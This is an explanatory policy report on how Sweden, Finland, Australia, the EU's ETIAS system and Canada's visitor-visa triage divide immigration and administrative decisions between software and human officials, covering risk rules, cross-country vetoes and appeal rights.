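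Australia's Parliament is considering bills that differ on how much software should be allowed to decide. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, in iTnews, reports that the Senate had passed a bill to ensure that assessors can override a tool that classifies older people's care needs, but the lower house had not yet done so. A disability insurance bill would let software exercise discretion, according to Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*.

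### Sweden's general permission and Finland's limits

Under section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or an agency may make it automatically. The Swedish Migration Agency therefore needs no separate immigration statute to automate its decisions. Section 28 does not limit automation to simple cases or to approvals.

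The safeguards are in the rest of the Act, which applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. An agency must normally give reasons, let people respond to important material before it decides against them, and correct obvious errors. People can appeal to a court. A weakness of this approach is that each agency decides for itself which cases are suitable for software, and an unsuitable choice may be discovered only when someone appeals.

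Finland was more cautious, partly because of a dispute over an immigration bill. In 2019 the parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected to the bill, which would have let the Finnish Immigration Service automate decisions, and called for general legislation instead. The resulting rules, in chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act, took effect in May 2023.

An authority must first work out which kinds of case need individual assessment. It may decide a case automatically if no part of it needs individual assessment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes models that learn their own criteria from past decisions. The authority must also tell people when it has decided their case automatically.

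Finland also requires that people be able to ask an official, free of charge, to reconsider an automatic decision. This requirement does not apply to decisions that give applicants everything they asked for. If an applicant's only remedy is an appeal to a court, the authority may therefore automate a full approval but not a refusal.

### A renewal with an unusual payslip

The Finnish rules depend on distinguishing fixed rules from discretion. Under a fixed rule, the facts determine the result, so any two competent officials would reach the same one. Discretion means the official has to weigh the circumstances or choose between lawful results. Many decisions involve both.

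Suppose a worker applies to renew a permit that requires an income of €2,000 a month. She normally earns €2,150, but her latest payslip shows €1,550 because she took unpaid leave to care for a sick child. Her average income falls short of the requirement over the last three months (€1,950) but meets it over the last twelve (€2,100).

If the law specifies a three-month average income, an official has no discretion and must refuse an applicant whose average is too low, just as a program would. If the law requires only "sufficient" income, someone has to choose the period over which to measure it. A programmer who chooses three months makes that judgement in advance for every applicant, and nobody will consider why a particular applicant earned less. If the law also allows exceptions for good reasons, an average alone cannot decide the case.

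In Finland, if the law left room for judgement, her application would go to an official, who could assess the unpaid leave and let the software complete the rest. But the software would first have to flag the case as unusual, and it couldn't do that if it received only monthly totals, which would show €1,550 without the reason. The safest design would send every application with a shortfall to an official and automate only those that clearly pass.

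An average clearly above the threshold can still be misleading. Another worker normally earns €1,850 a month, but a single €750 bonus raises his three-month average to €2,100. The program approves him, although his regular pay is below the threshold.

Section 28 of the Swedish Act would let the agency automate both decisions. If the permit rules required an individual judgement and the program skipped it, the first worker would have to appeal to get one, while the second worker's approval would probably stand.

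Section 495A in Australia does not separate fixed rules from discretion either. According to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, a Senate committee raised this with the home affairs minister and warned that a program could restrict discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" to cases that officials should decide on their merits. Under the department's stated practice, only an officer could refuse the first worker. That requirement comes from how the department chose to design its systems, so a future minister could change it without asking Parliament to amend section 495A.

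## ETIAS: automatic approval, with officials for every hit

In Australia, departmental practice is that only an officer may refuse a visa. The EU has put a similar rule into the law on ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System. When ETIAS opens, visa-exempt travellers will have to apply online before a short trip to any of 30 European countries. An authorisation will cost €20, last three years or until the passport expires, and allow stays of up to 90 days in any 180, according to *ЕУ СÈ УШТЕ НЕМА ДАТУМ* (pblazevski, 2026) in the Macedonian newspaper Vecer. An authorisation will not guarantee entry.

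*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) divides the work between software and officials. The software, called the ETIAS Central System, may issue an authorisation but may not refuse one. The ETIAS Central Unit, a team at the EU's border agency, Frontex, checks whether hits are genuine. A national unit in one of the participating countries then approves or refuses the application.

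### What the software checks

Applicants give their identity and passport details, address, education, occupation and the country where they will stay first. They also answer questions about criminal convictions, visits to conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. After they complete the form and pay the fee, the software runs the checks in Article 20.

Most of the checks are database searches. The Schengen Information System (SIS), which police and border guards across Europe share, holds alerts on stolen passports, wanted people and people banned from entry. The Entry/Exit System (EES), which records border crossings, shows whether the applicant has overstayed or been refused entry. The software also searches earlier ETIAS applications, visa refusals, asylum records, data from the EU police agency Europol, and two Interpol databases of travel documents. A 2021 amendment, reproduced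 in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)4* (2021), added a system that shows which EU countries hold criminal records on a non-EU citizen.

Under the amendment, a hit arises when all or some of the data correspond "fully or partially" to a record, and the European Commission sets the detailed conditions. Partial matching finds wanted people who spell their names differently from the record, but it also produces hits for people who merely have a similar name and date of birth.

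The software must search Interpol's databases, but only if it can do so without revealing anything to the alert's owner. Otherwise, a government that had entered an alert on a dissident could learn that the person was planning a trip to Europe.

The software then checks the application against a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime, or thought likely to commit it. Europol and national governments supply the entries, and before adding one they must assess how it would affect the share of applications that officials have to process. Lastly, the software applies risk rules, which describe kinds of traveller rather than named people.

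If none of these checks produces a hit, Article 21 tells the software to issue the authorisation, and no official considers the application.

### Checking that the hit is genuine

Article 22 gives the Central Unit 12 hours to compare the application with whatever triggered the hit. If the two do not correspond and there is no other hit, staff delete the false hit and the software issues the authorisation. If they correspond, or doubts remain about the applicant's identity, the case goes to a national unit. An application whose only hit is a "yes" to a background question also goes to the national unit, because there is no record to compare it with.

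Suppose a Brazilian teacher has the same name as a woman whom Spain has banned from entry, but a different date of birth and passport number. Central Unit staff can see the difference within minutes and delete the hit, so no national official handles her case.

The check protects someone who matches a risk rule much less, because staff verify only that the application fits the rule. If a rule covers men in their twenties from a certain city, a 24-year-old man who lives there is a correct hit whether or not he poses any risk. Staff could catch a faulty comparison, but Article 22 does not require them to assess whether the suspicion is reasonable.

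### When the official has to refuse

The software assigns each remaining case to a country. If one country supplied the data behind the hit, that country decides. If several did, Article 25 sets an order of priority among them. If no country supplied the data, as when a risk rule produced the hit, the case goes to the country where the applicant intends to stay first.

Article 26 sets out what the national unit must do with each kind of hit. The table follows the 2018 text of the EU regulation. The 2021 amendment revised the article and added more database checks.

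| Hit | What the national unit must do |
|---|---|
| SIS lists the passport as lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalid | Refuse |
| SIS contains an alert refusing the applicant entry and stay | Refuse |
| Interpol lists the passport as lost or stolen | Assess the risk and decide |
| The applicant is wanted for arrest | Assess the risk and decide |
| The applicant has overstayed, or authorities have refused them entry, a visa or an ETIAS authorisation | Assess the risk and decide |
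| The applicant answered "yes" to a background question | Assess the risk and decide |
| The applicant matches the watchlist | Assess the security risk and decide |
| The applicant matches a risk rule | Assess security, immigration and epidemic risks individually and decide |

For the first two kinds of hit, an official must make the decision but has to refuse if the record matches the applicant. The official may still notice that the record belongs to someone else, so the applicant gets a second check for mistaken identity after the Central Unit's. But once the match is certain, the official cannot consider how old the entry ban is, why a country imposed it or why the applicant wants to travel. The national unit must also refuse if another country it has to consult gives a negative opinion, but a negative opinion from Europol does not require a refusal.

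The official has no discretion to change the result, so this is not meaningful human involvement as Britain's data protection regulator describes it. An official in some country did exercise judgement when imposing the ban, as a defender of the rule could point out, but that official may have acted years ago and knew nothing about the present trip.

Article 24 gives better treatment to relatives of EU citizens who have a right of free movement. The national unit must find out why a country entered the alert against them, and must ignore the alert if the reason was a risk of illegal immigration. Officials can therefore check the reason for an alert, but the regulation does not require them to do so for most applicants. In exceptional cases, a country may also admit a refused applicant to its own territory, for example on humanitarian grounds.

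The seriousness of a hit does not determine whether it leads to refusal or a risk assessment. A lost passport leads to refusal if it appears in SIS but to an assessment if it appears only in Interpol's database, perhaps because Interpol's entries come from governments all over the world. Someone wanted for arrest also gets an assessment. A refusal might warn them to stay away, whereas an approval could bring them to a border where police are waiting.

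### How the risk rules are built

The regulation is strictest about the risk rules. A national unit may never "take a decision automatically on the basis of a hit" from one of them, whether to approve or to refuse, and the official must assess each applicant individually.

Under Article 33 of the European Union's regulation, the European Commission first defines the risks. It uses statistics on groups of travellers with unusually high rates of overstaying, being turned away at the border or being refused an ETIAS authorisation. Governments can add evidence about security threats, and health bodies about epidemics. The Commission must review the specific risks at least every six months.

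The Central Unit turns each risk into a rule, which can combine an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. For example, if many unemployed young men from one city had overstayed, a rule might flag unemployed men aged 20 to 29 who live there. Rules must be targeted and proportionate. They must not be based solely on age or sex, or use information that reveals characteristics such as race, religion or political opinion.

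Two boards advise on the rules, but neither can veto them. The Screening Board consists of representatives of the national units and Europol, so the offices that will review the hits also help advise on the rules that produce them. The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board examines how the rules affect privacy and discrimination. Its members come from Frontex's fundamental rights office and consultative forum, the EU's data protection bodies and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

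The ban on using race does not prevent indirect discrimination. *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026), by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, describes a guidance note from the Guidance Board. The note gives nationality and place of residence as examples of prohibited indicators because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board's example is Detroit, which it says is 80% African American. A rule that flagged Detroit residents would mostly flag black travellers, although the form has no question about race.

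This advice is hard to reconcile with Article 33, which expressly allows rules to use nationality and residence. If the Central Unit stopped using both, only age, sex, education and occupation would remain, and a rule cannot be based on age and sex alone. The board may mean only that nationality and residence must not serve as substitutes for race. Its advice does not bind the Central Unit, so it matters a great deal whether Frontex tests each rule for its effect on different groups before using it.

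The statistics could also reinforce themselves. The Commission may use past ETIAS refusals to define a risk. If officials trust a rule too much and refuse most of the people it flags, that group's refusal rate will rise, which will look like evidence for the rule. Figures on overstaying are less prone to this problem because they record what travellers did, but they don't cover the people whom officials kept out.

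### How long officials have

A decision is normally due within 96 hours of the submission of a complete, paid application, but it can take longer if the official needs more from the applicant.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Central Unit checks the hit | 12 hours after receiving the file |
| A consulted country or Europol replies | 60 hours after notification |
| National unit decides or asks for more information | 96 hours after the application |
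| Applicant sends the information | 10 days after receiving the request |
| National unit decides on the new information | 96 hours after receiving it |
| National unit invites the applicant to an interview | 72 hours after receiving the information |
| Interview takes place | 10 days after the invitation |
| National unit decides after the interview | 48 hours |

If everyone uses the full time, an applicant who has to send documents waits 18 days, and one who also has an interview waits 29. Interviews are a last resort when serious doubts remain. They take place at the nearest consulate, or by video if the applicant prefers and the consulate is more than 500 kilometres away.

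The first 96 hours can leave the national unit little time. If the Central Unit takes 12 hours and a consulted country then takes 60, the national unit has 24 hours left, which may fall on a weekend. An official who is unsure can gain time by asking for documents, but only from a list of options the Commission has drawn up in advance.

### How many cases there might be

When the Commission proposed ETIAS in 2016, it forecast that the number of visa-exempt travellers to the Schengen area would rise from 30 million in 2014 to 39 million in 2020. It expected the software to approve more than 95% of applications automatically. The forecast predates the pandemic and Britain's departure from the EU, which added British citizens to those who will need an authorisation.

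An authorisation lasts up to three years, so the number of applications a year depends on how many of the 39 million annual travellers are repeat visitors. If the same people came every year, about a third of them, or 13 million, would apply in a typical year. If nobody came back within three years, all 39 million would apply. With hits on 5% of applications, officials would receive between 650,000 and 1.95 million cases a year.

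The time available for each case is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases. The table uses illustrative staffing levels of 250 reviewers in the Central Unit and 1,000 across all the national units, with each reviewer spending 1,600 hours a year on hits. The last row assumes that every hit reaches a national unit.

| | 13 million applications | 39 million applications |
|---|---|---|
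| Hits a year | 650,000 | 1,950,000 |
| Hits a day | 1,800 | 5,300 |
| Central Unit's time for each hit | 37 minutes | 12 minutes |
| National unit's time for each case | 2 hours 28 minutes | 49 minutes |

Officials can compare a name, a date of birth and a passport number in twelve minutes. In forty-nine minutes, they have to search several databases, perhaps consult another country, judge the risk and write down their reasons. That is far more time than the two minutes that critics report for Canadian visa officers, but it is only an average. The time for each case would halve if applications doubled before the summer holidays, or if loose matching and broad risk rules raised the share of hits from 5% to 10%.

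The work will not be spread evenly either. Cases from risk rules go to the country of first intended stay, so popular holiday destinations will get more of them. Countries that enter many alerts will also receive the cases those alerts produce. A country with 15% of the cases and 5% of the reviewers would have a third of the average time per case, or about 16 minutes at the higher volume.

### Whether a reviewer can question a risk rule

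Gugliotta and Elbi's warning that officials may come to defer to the software applies most strongly to the risk rules, because a hit from a risk rule shows only that the applicant fits a description. With a database hit, an official can read the record and see which country entered it.

Suppose that 6% of the unemployed young men covered by the rule overstayed on earlier visits, compared with 1% of all visitors. Even at that higher rate, 94 of every 100 men the rule flags would leave on time. The official has to pick out the other six using a short form and databases in which most of the men have no record. Refusing all 100 would be wrong in 94 cases, and approving them all would be wrong in six. If an approved traveller overstays, the file will show that an official let him in despite the hit.

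The reviewers' software may add to the pressure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1028* (2021) lists the functions it must have. By default, the software sorts cases by the time left before the next step is due, and it displays that time along with deadline warnings. For a hit from a risk rule, it prepares a file with the applicant's name, birth details, nationality and passport, which officials can use to search other records. The file leaves out address, education and occupation, although the rule may depend on them. Officials can find these details in the full application, but no listed function covers the statistics behind a rule or how often its earlier hits proved justified.

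The regulation does give officials a good reason not to rely on the hit alone. It defines a travel authorisation as a decision indicating that there are no "factual indications or reasonable grounds based on factual indications" that the person poses a risk (reproduced by Eurlexa, 2021). Because a high overstay rate is a fact about a group rather than about the applicant, an official who finds nothing else could argue that the applicant should be approved, and a refused applicant could argue the same on appeal. No court has yet decided whether a risk-rule hit counts as a factual indication.

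The European Union's regulation also requires a record of each operation, including its date and time, the data used and the staff member who assessed the risk. That person must enter a justification whether they approve or refuse the application. The European Commission's decision allows staff to upload the result of an assessment but not the justification, so they apparently have to write the reasons into each file. An auditor could use these records to find an office that gives every flagged applicant the same reason.

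The 2021 amendment gave national units direct, read-only access to the other EU databases. This helps officials review a hit from an old visa refusal, where the record may explain what happened, but it helps less with a hit from a risk rule, because there may be no record to read.

Refused applicants can appeal in the country that refused them, under its national law, and can see the information in their file under data protection rules. For someone in Seoul planning a week in Lisbon, an appeal in Portugal may cost more than the trip. If few people appeal, most wrong refusals will stay uncorrected unless auditors look for them. An appeal also concerns only one person's refusal, even when a bad rule affects everyone who fits it.

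Some of the promised safeguards were still missing in early 2026. In a March report cited by Statewatch, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the data protection impact assessment and related guidelines would not be ready. It blamed continuing legal uncertainty on the Commission, which had not issued guidance due in 2024. These criticisms carry some weight because Frontex will run the Central Unit.

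It is also unclear how far ETIAS will use AI. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large databases, has said the system may use AI, and Statewatch reads one of the agency's reports as allowing AI alone to identify someone as a risk. AI could lawfully help find patterns for new rules or sort the officials' queue. But a refusal based only on an AI model's output would break the ban in Article 26, and the EU court's passenger-data ruling is a strong argument against rules that change by themselves.

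The same court now has a case about ETIAS. The Ligue des droits humains, the group behind the passenger-data case, is challenging the Belgian law that implements the regulation. Belgium defines a security risk broadly enough to include threats to public order or to a country's international relations. The court must decide whether this breaches the principle that authorities may process personal data only for specified purposes. A narrower definition would also help reviewers, who cannot easily reject a suspicion of risk when the definition is so broad.

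### Still no launch date

As of December 2026, ETIAS is not operating or accepting applications. The EU used to give the last quarter of 2026 as the start date on its official website, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*, but now promises only to announce a date several months in advance. In July the Commission told the British consumer group Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place", according to the group's *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

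The main obstacle to launching ETIAS is the Entry/Exit System, which became fully operational in April 2026. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reports that the system caused software problems and long queues at major border crossings, and that the EU wants it to be completely stable before ETIAS starts. The ETIAS risk rules also depend on the system, because its records are the main source of statistics on overstaying. pblazevski reported that by November the EU was expected to launch ETIAS in 2027 but had not confirmed a date.

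There are therefore no operating data yet on how many applications produce hits, how many hits the Central Unit deletes as false, or how often national officials approve someone whom a risk rule has flagged. The regulation requires the Commission to examine the criminal-records check one year after a transition period that follows the launch, which means 2028 at the earliest.

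## When one European country can block another's approval

An official may conclude that an ETIAS applicant poses no risk and still have to refuse because another country objects. Article 28 of the European Union's ETIAS regulation lets a country block approval this way if its records produced a hit on the application. A similar rule already applies to Schengen visas, the short-stay visas that travellers without a visa exemption need. The few available figures on objections and the leading court judgment concern those visas.

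### How Poland could stop Portugal

Suppose Polish border guards turn away an Argentine photographer in March because she cannot show enough money for her stay. In September Portuguese border guards also turn her away, because her passport is about to expire. She renews the passport and applies for an ETIAS authorisation to spend two weeks in Lisbon. The software finds both refusals in the Entry/Exit System, and staff at the ETIAS Central Unit confirm that the records are hers.

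Neither record is an alert in the Schengen Information System (SIS), so under Article 25 Portugal decides, because its record is newer. If only Poland had held a record, or if Poland had entered a SIS alert banning her from entry, Poland would have handled the application. Consultation therefore matters most for less serious records, which leave the deciding country a choice.

The Central Unit notifies the Polish national unit, which can read her application file. Poland has 60 hours to give a reasoned opinion, positive or negative. If it does not reply in time, its opinion counts as positive. If weekend hours count, the deadline for a notification sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday is 6 a.m. on Monday.

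If Poland's opinion is negative, Portugal must refuse her, even though the Portuguese official has seen her new passport and thinks Poland is wrong. A positive opinion doesn't bind Portugal, which could still refuse her after its own assessment.

Poland can also have Portugal ask her for more documents, and Portugal must then consult Poland again about her reply. After receiving extra documents, Portugal may consult other countries too, including ones that hold no record on her. As Article 28 is worded, a negative opinion from any of them would also bind Portugal, so an official inclined to approve has a reason not to consult them. The article does not specify whether a later positive opinion cancels an earlier negative one.

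Under a 2021 amendment reproduced by EU Monitor, only the Polish and Portuguese units can see Poland's opinion while officials process the application. This stops one country's view from influencing another's, but it also makes it harder for the Central Unit to notice when a country objects on weak grounds.

Europol has less power, probably because it has no territory of its own to protect. When its data produce a hit, the Central Unit consults it under Article 29, with the same deadline and treatment of silence. If Europol's opinion is negative, Portugal may still approve the application, but it must justify the decision and record its reasons in the file.

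### Consultation on Schengen visas

Under Article 22 of the Visa Code, the EU law on short-stay visas, a country can require the others to consult it about every applicant of a particular nationality or group. According to Dorn, Jans and colleagues (2019) in *Access to legal remedies against a visa refusal based on an objection*, an expert opinion from a law clinic in Amsterdam, the list of nationalities grew from 30 countries in 2013 to 38 in 2017, mostly African, Asian and Arabic-speaking. The list also includes refugees and stateless people. Unlike an ETIAS consultation, which normally starts because a country holds a record on the applicant, a visa consultation can concern someone no country has a record of.

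| | ETIAS: another country | ETIAS: Europol | Schengen visa: another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | Its data produced a hit | Its data produced a hit | The applicant's nationality or group |
| Time to reply | 60 hours | 60 hours | 7 calendar days |
| No reply | Positive opinion | Positive opinion | No objection |
| Negative reply | The deciding country must refuse | The deciding country may approve, with reasons | The deciding country must refuse an ordinary visa |

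Governments disagreed about the purpose of visa consultation when they negotiated the Visa Code. Some said they mainly wanted to know which visas other countries were issuing, rather than to request refusals. Others doubted that consultation added much, or resented waiting for an answer. Dorn and colleagues infer that governments did not intend to give objections much weight. But the Dutch authorities automatically refused visas when another country objected, and a Swiss federal court held in 2012 that an objection has the effect of a veto.

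Frasca (2020), in *Court of Justice of the European Union, judgement of 24 november 2020*, argues that an objection is not a veto, because the deciding country can still admit the person to its own territory. Article 25 of the Visa Code allows a visa with limited territorial validity on humanitarian grounds, in the national interest or because of international obligations. The visa is normally valid only in the country that issues it, and can cover other countries only if they consent. Article 44 of the ETIAS regulation contains an equivalent provision.

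An objecting country can block the ordinary visa, which is valid throughout the Schengen area. As Frasca notes, it cannot completely close another country's territory to the applicant, because that country can still issue a limited visa, but only in exceptional cases. The Swiss court considered a limited visa for the applicant before it and found no grounds for one. A photographer who wants to spend two weeks in Lisbon probably wouldn't get one either.

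### How often countries object

Figures on objections are scarce and old. Dorn and colleagues reproduce figures that the German government gave its parliament in 2012, covering October 2011 to September 2012.

| | Consultations | Result | Rate per 1,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany consulted other countries | 1,440,397 | 2,293 refusals | 1.6 |
| Other countries consulted Germany | 1,603,433 | 3,050 objections | 1.9 |

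The share of applicants who faced an objection may have been higher, because several countries can require consultation about the same person. For example, if each application in the first row involved four consultations, the 2,293 refusals would come from about 360,000 applications, a rate of 6.4 per 1,000.

The Dutch foreign ministry reported about 142 refusals caused by another country's objection in 2017, and 195 in 2018 by early December. The Netherlands received around 621,000 visa applications in 2017, so about one in 4,400 failed for this reason. The Dutch refused around a tenth of all applications that year, mostly because they doubted the applicant would go home or because the application did not meet formal requirements, such as the one for income. The ministry would not disclose which countries objected or to which nationalities.

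Objections to visas therefore seem to be rare, but these numbers do not show how many objections were justified or how carefully the consulted officials worked. A country that never opened a file would count as not objecting, as would one that studied it and found nothing. ETIAS will probably produce more objections per consultation, because the consulted country will usually hold a record on the applicant.

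### The judgment in R.N.N.S. and K.A.

The leading ruling on objections is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken (Judgment)* (2020), better known as R.N.N.S. and K.A. after the two applicants' initials. R.N.N.S., an Egyptian, applied for a visa in 2017 to visit his parents-in-law in the Netherlands. K.A., a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia, applied in 2018 to visit her children in the Netherlands. Hungary objected to his visa and Germany to hers, and the Dutch refused both.

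Dutch officials ticked a box on the standard refusal form stating that one or more countries considered the applicant a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The officials did not say which threat they meant or which country had objected. R.N.N.S. learned only during his court case that Hungary had objected, and then wrote to Hungarian diplomats in several countries. None explained the objection or even told him which Hungarian authority had made it. K.A. guessed that Germany had objected to his application and asked the Dutch minister to find out why, but the minister refused.

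The minister argued that Dutch courts could not review the objecting country's reasons, and that applicants had to sue in that country. A Dutch court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether this gave applicants the effective remedy that Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

The CJEU held that a country refusing a visa because of another's objection must tell the applicant:

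- which country objected;
- the specific ground for refusal;
- the essence of the reasons for the objection, "where appropriate";
- which authority to contact about remedies in the objecting country.

The judges then divided the review between two sets of courts. Dutch courts can check whether the authorities followed the consultation procedure, whether the objection concerns this applicant and whether the refusal gives the required information. Only the courts of the objecting country, Hungary or Germany, can decide whether the objection was justified.

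The CJEU required the refusing country to have rules that protect the applicant's right to a remedy. The refusing country's courts might, for example, ask the objecting country for information or let that country's authorities take part in the appeal. Whichever method they use, the courts may not finally dismiss the appeal until the applicant has had a practical chance to challenge the objection.

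Frasca welcomes the duty to give reasons but considers the judgment harsh on applicants, who must now deal with two countries and may have no connection with the one that objected. Dorn and colleagues warned about this before the ruling, citing the Dutch national ombudsman's finding that it is "(almost) impossible" for visa applicants to litigate in a foreign language and legal system. A case abroad can also take too long to help someone planning a short visit. The CJEU's safeguards reduce these problems only if national courts enforce them, for example by refusing to close a Dutch case while Hungary ignores the applicant's letters.

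### What a refused ETIAS traveller could do

No court has yet applied the judgment to ETIAS, but the same right to an effective remedy covers ETIAS refusals, and the refusal form already reflects the ruling. Karaiskou and Vavoula note in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the form has an entry for another country's negative opinion, which names the country. Officials must also fill in a free-text box with the facts and further reasoning, whereas the similar box on the visa form appears to be optional. Article 28 requires Poland to give reasons, so the Portuguese official should have some to pass on.

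These rights would help the photographer most if Poland had confused her with someone else. She would learn that Poland had objected, and a Portuguese court could check whether the objection was about her.

The Portuguese appeal would help much less if the record were hers but wrong. Suppose the Polish guards had let her in after a second check, and someone had forgotten to delete the refusal. A Portuguese court could not overturn Poland's opinion, so she would have to approach the Polish authorities, and perhaps a Polish court. Such errors are plausible. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that found misspelt names and wrongly recorded nationalities in SIS and in the database of visa applications.

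Few travellers try to correct their records. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, people made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the visa database between September 2011 and December 2015. The photographer's holiday would probably be over before Poland answered, but she would still have good reason to write, because her refusal is now an ETIAS record too and will produce a hit the next time she applies. The record will show that Portugal refused her, even though the Portuguese official wanted to approve her application.

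If the only hit came from a risk rule instead, the law would not require a consultation, and a Portuguese court could review the whole decision. But she might not know what to contest, because the form may state only that she presents an "illegal immigration risk". Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that she may never learn that profiling played a part. Officials will keep the rules secret so that travellers cannot tailor their answers.

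Csatlós (2024), in *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*, argues that a general description of how ETIAS works cannot explain a particular refusal. The reasons have to include facts as well as law, and giving them may reveal information about the profiling. Karaiskou and Vavoula propose, as a compromise, that officials explain the hit in plain language, without disclosing the exact indicators, and state what they considered in their own assessment. If the photographer were suspected of planning to overstay, she could then respond with proof of a job and a record of leaving other countries on time.

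The hardest case would combine a risk rule with a veto. If Portugal asked an applicant for documents and then chose to consult Poland, Poland could object even if it had no record on her. The form would name Poland, but the suspicion would have started with a rule written by the Central Unit. A Portuguese court could not review the merits of the objection, and a Polish court might see only a Polish official's opinion. The articles on consultation don't require either country to tell her about the rule.

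### A second opinion that can only block

Countries in the Schengen area do not routinely check travellers at the borders between them, so a Portuguese approval would also let the photographer travel on to Poland. The European Commission's *EU visa policy* (2024) describes the common visa policy as a way to compensate for the end of those checks. On this view, Poland should have a say because it shares the risk. Its officials can also interpret their own record better than a Portuguese official can. Because silence counts as approval, Poland can block the approval only if one of its officials writes a reasoned opinion.

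However, the Polish official may know one old fact about the photographer, while the Portuguese official has examined everything else. Poland also loses little by objecting, since the photographer misses her trip and Portugal loses a visitor. And because only negative opinions are binding, Poland can correct Portugal for being too lenient but not for being too strict.

To calculate the effect on errors in a simple case, suppose that each official would wrongly refuse 5% of harmless travellers and wrongly approve 30% of risky ones, and that they judge independently. If *n* officials must all approve, a harmless traveller gets through with probability 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> and a risky one with probability 0.3<sup>*n*</sup>.

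| Officials who must agree | Harmless travellers refused, per 1,000 | Risky travellers approved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 98 | 9 |
| 3 | 143 | 3 |

The first consultation stops 21 more of every 100 risky travellers and wrongly refuses 48 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. The second stops only six more per 100 risky travellers but wrongly refuses another 45 per 1,000 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many applicants are risky and how much harm they would do.

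In practice, officials do not judge independently, because they read the same file and may both believe the same misleading record. A second opinion therefore adds fewer refusals than an independent one would, but it also catches fewer risky travellers. If the Polish official only confirms that the old refusal exists and objects because of it, the photographer's case gets no second judgement. Portugal must still refuse her, even though its official examined the application and would have approved it.

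The rule for Europol is milder. If it applied here, Portugal could approve her despite Poland's objection by giving written reasons, but it would then be accepting a risk on Poland's behalf. Issuing territorially limited authorisations more freely would be fairer to both countries, since Portugal would admit her only to its own territory. However, without routine checks at internal borders, little would stop her from travelling on to Warsaw.

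## Canada's visitor visas: automatic approval, refusal by officers only

Canada already runs a system much like the one the EU plans. Most travellers who need no visa must get an electronic travel authorization (eTA) before flying to Canada, and software can grant it without an officer. Travellers who need a visa apply for a temporary resident visa, usually called a visitor visa. Software may approve only part of those applications, and an officer decides the rest.

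### Who decides what

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) considers both an applicant's eligibility for the programme and their admissibility, meaning whether anything bars them from the country, such as a criminal record, a security risk or a false statement. The table is based on IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Programme | What software may approve | Source of the rules |
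|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorization | The whole application | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary measure) | The whole application | Officers |
| Visitor visas from abroad | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Spouses and partners | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |
| Work permit extensions | Eligibility | Officers |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part only | Officers |

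Software that can approve a whole application follows only rules that officers wrote. IRCC uses machine-learned rules for approvals only when an officer still makes the final decision.

IRCC refused fewer than one in a hundred eTA applications in 2018. Its *PACP* (2023), an answer to a question in Parliament, lists 3,943,626 approvals, including those that officers made, and 35,371 refusals.

The legal basis is section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes the section as permitting automated systems to make decisions, without distinguishing approvals from refusals. It presents the rule against automatic refusals as the department's own approach. In Australia, too, the law allows more automation than the immigration department uses.

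### How an application reaches a tier

IRCC began using software for online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it updated the China and India models and added a third for the rest of the world. By then the software had helped process more than a million applications, according to IRCC (2022). Immigration News Canada (2026) reports that IRCC's automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across all programmes since 2017.

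*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the process in detail, based partly on interviews with immigration officials. About nine in ten of the 198 people Nalbandian approached declined to take part, but IRCC staff reviewed and approved her diagram of the steps. The paper covers the models for China and India before the 2022 update.

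The software first applies rules that officers wrote to pick out applications that show signs of a problem, such as a possible criminal record, or need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. An officer then handles these applications in the usual way. For China, IRCC's Beijing office wrote the rules using statistics, industry trends and past cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, Meurrens Law's summary of documents that the government released.

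The remaining applications go through a second set of rules, which software derived from officers' past decisions by building decision trees. In a decision tree, the answer to each question about an application leads either to another question or to an end point called a leaf. To build the trees, the software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that reliably predicted whether officers had approved or refused the application.

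IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so this example is invented. A decision tree might sort applicants first by whether they have held a Canadian visa in the past ten years, then by whether they left on time, and then by whether the new trip is shorter than a month. Suppose 2,000 past applications met all three conditions, and officers approved 1,984 of them, or 99.2%. IRCC's threshold for automatic approval is 99%, so new applicants who meet the conditions would qualify. If officers had approved only 1,900, or 95%, new applicants would not qualify.

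The result is one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1** holds the simplest cases, such as a returning visitor with a good travel record. The software approves eligibility.
- **Tier 2** holds cases of medium complexity. An officer assesses eligibility.
- **Tier 3** holds the most complex cases. An officer assesses eligibility here too.

In every tier, an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision.

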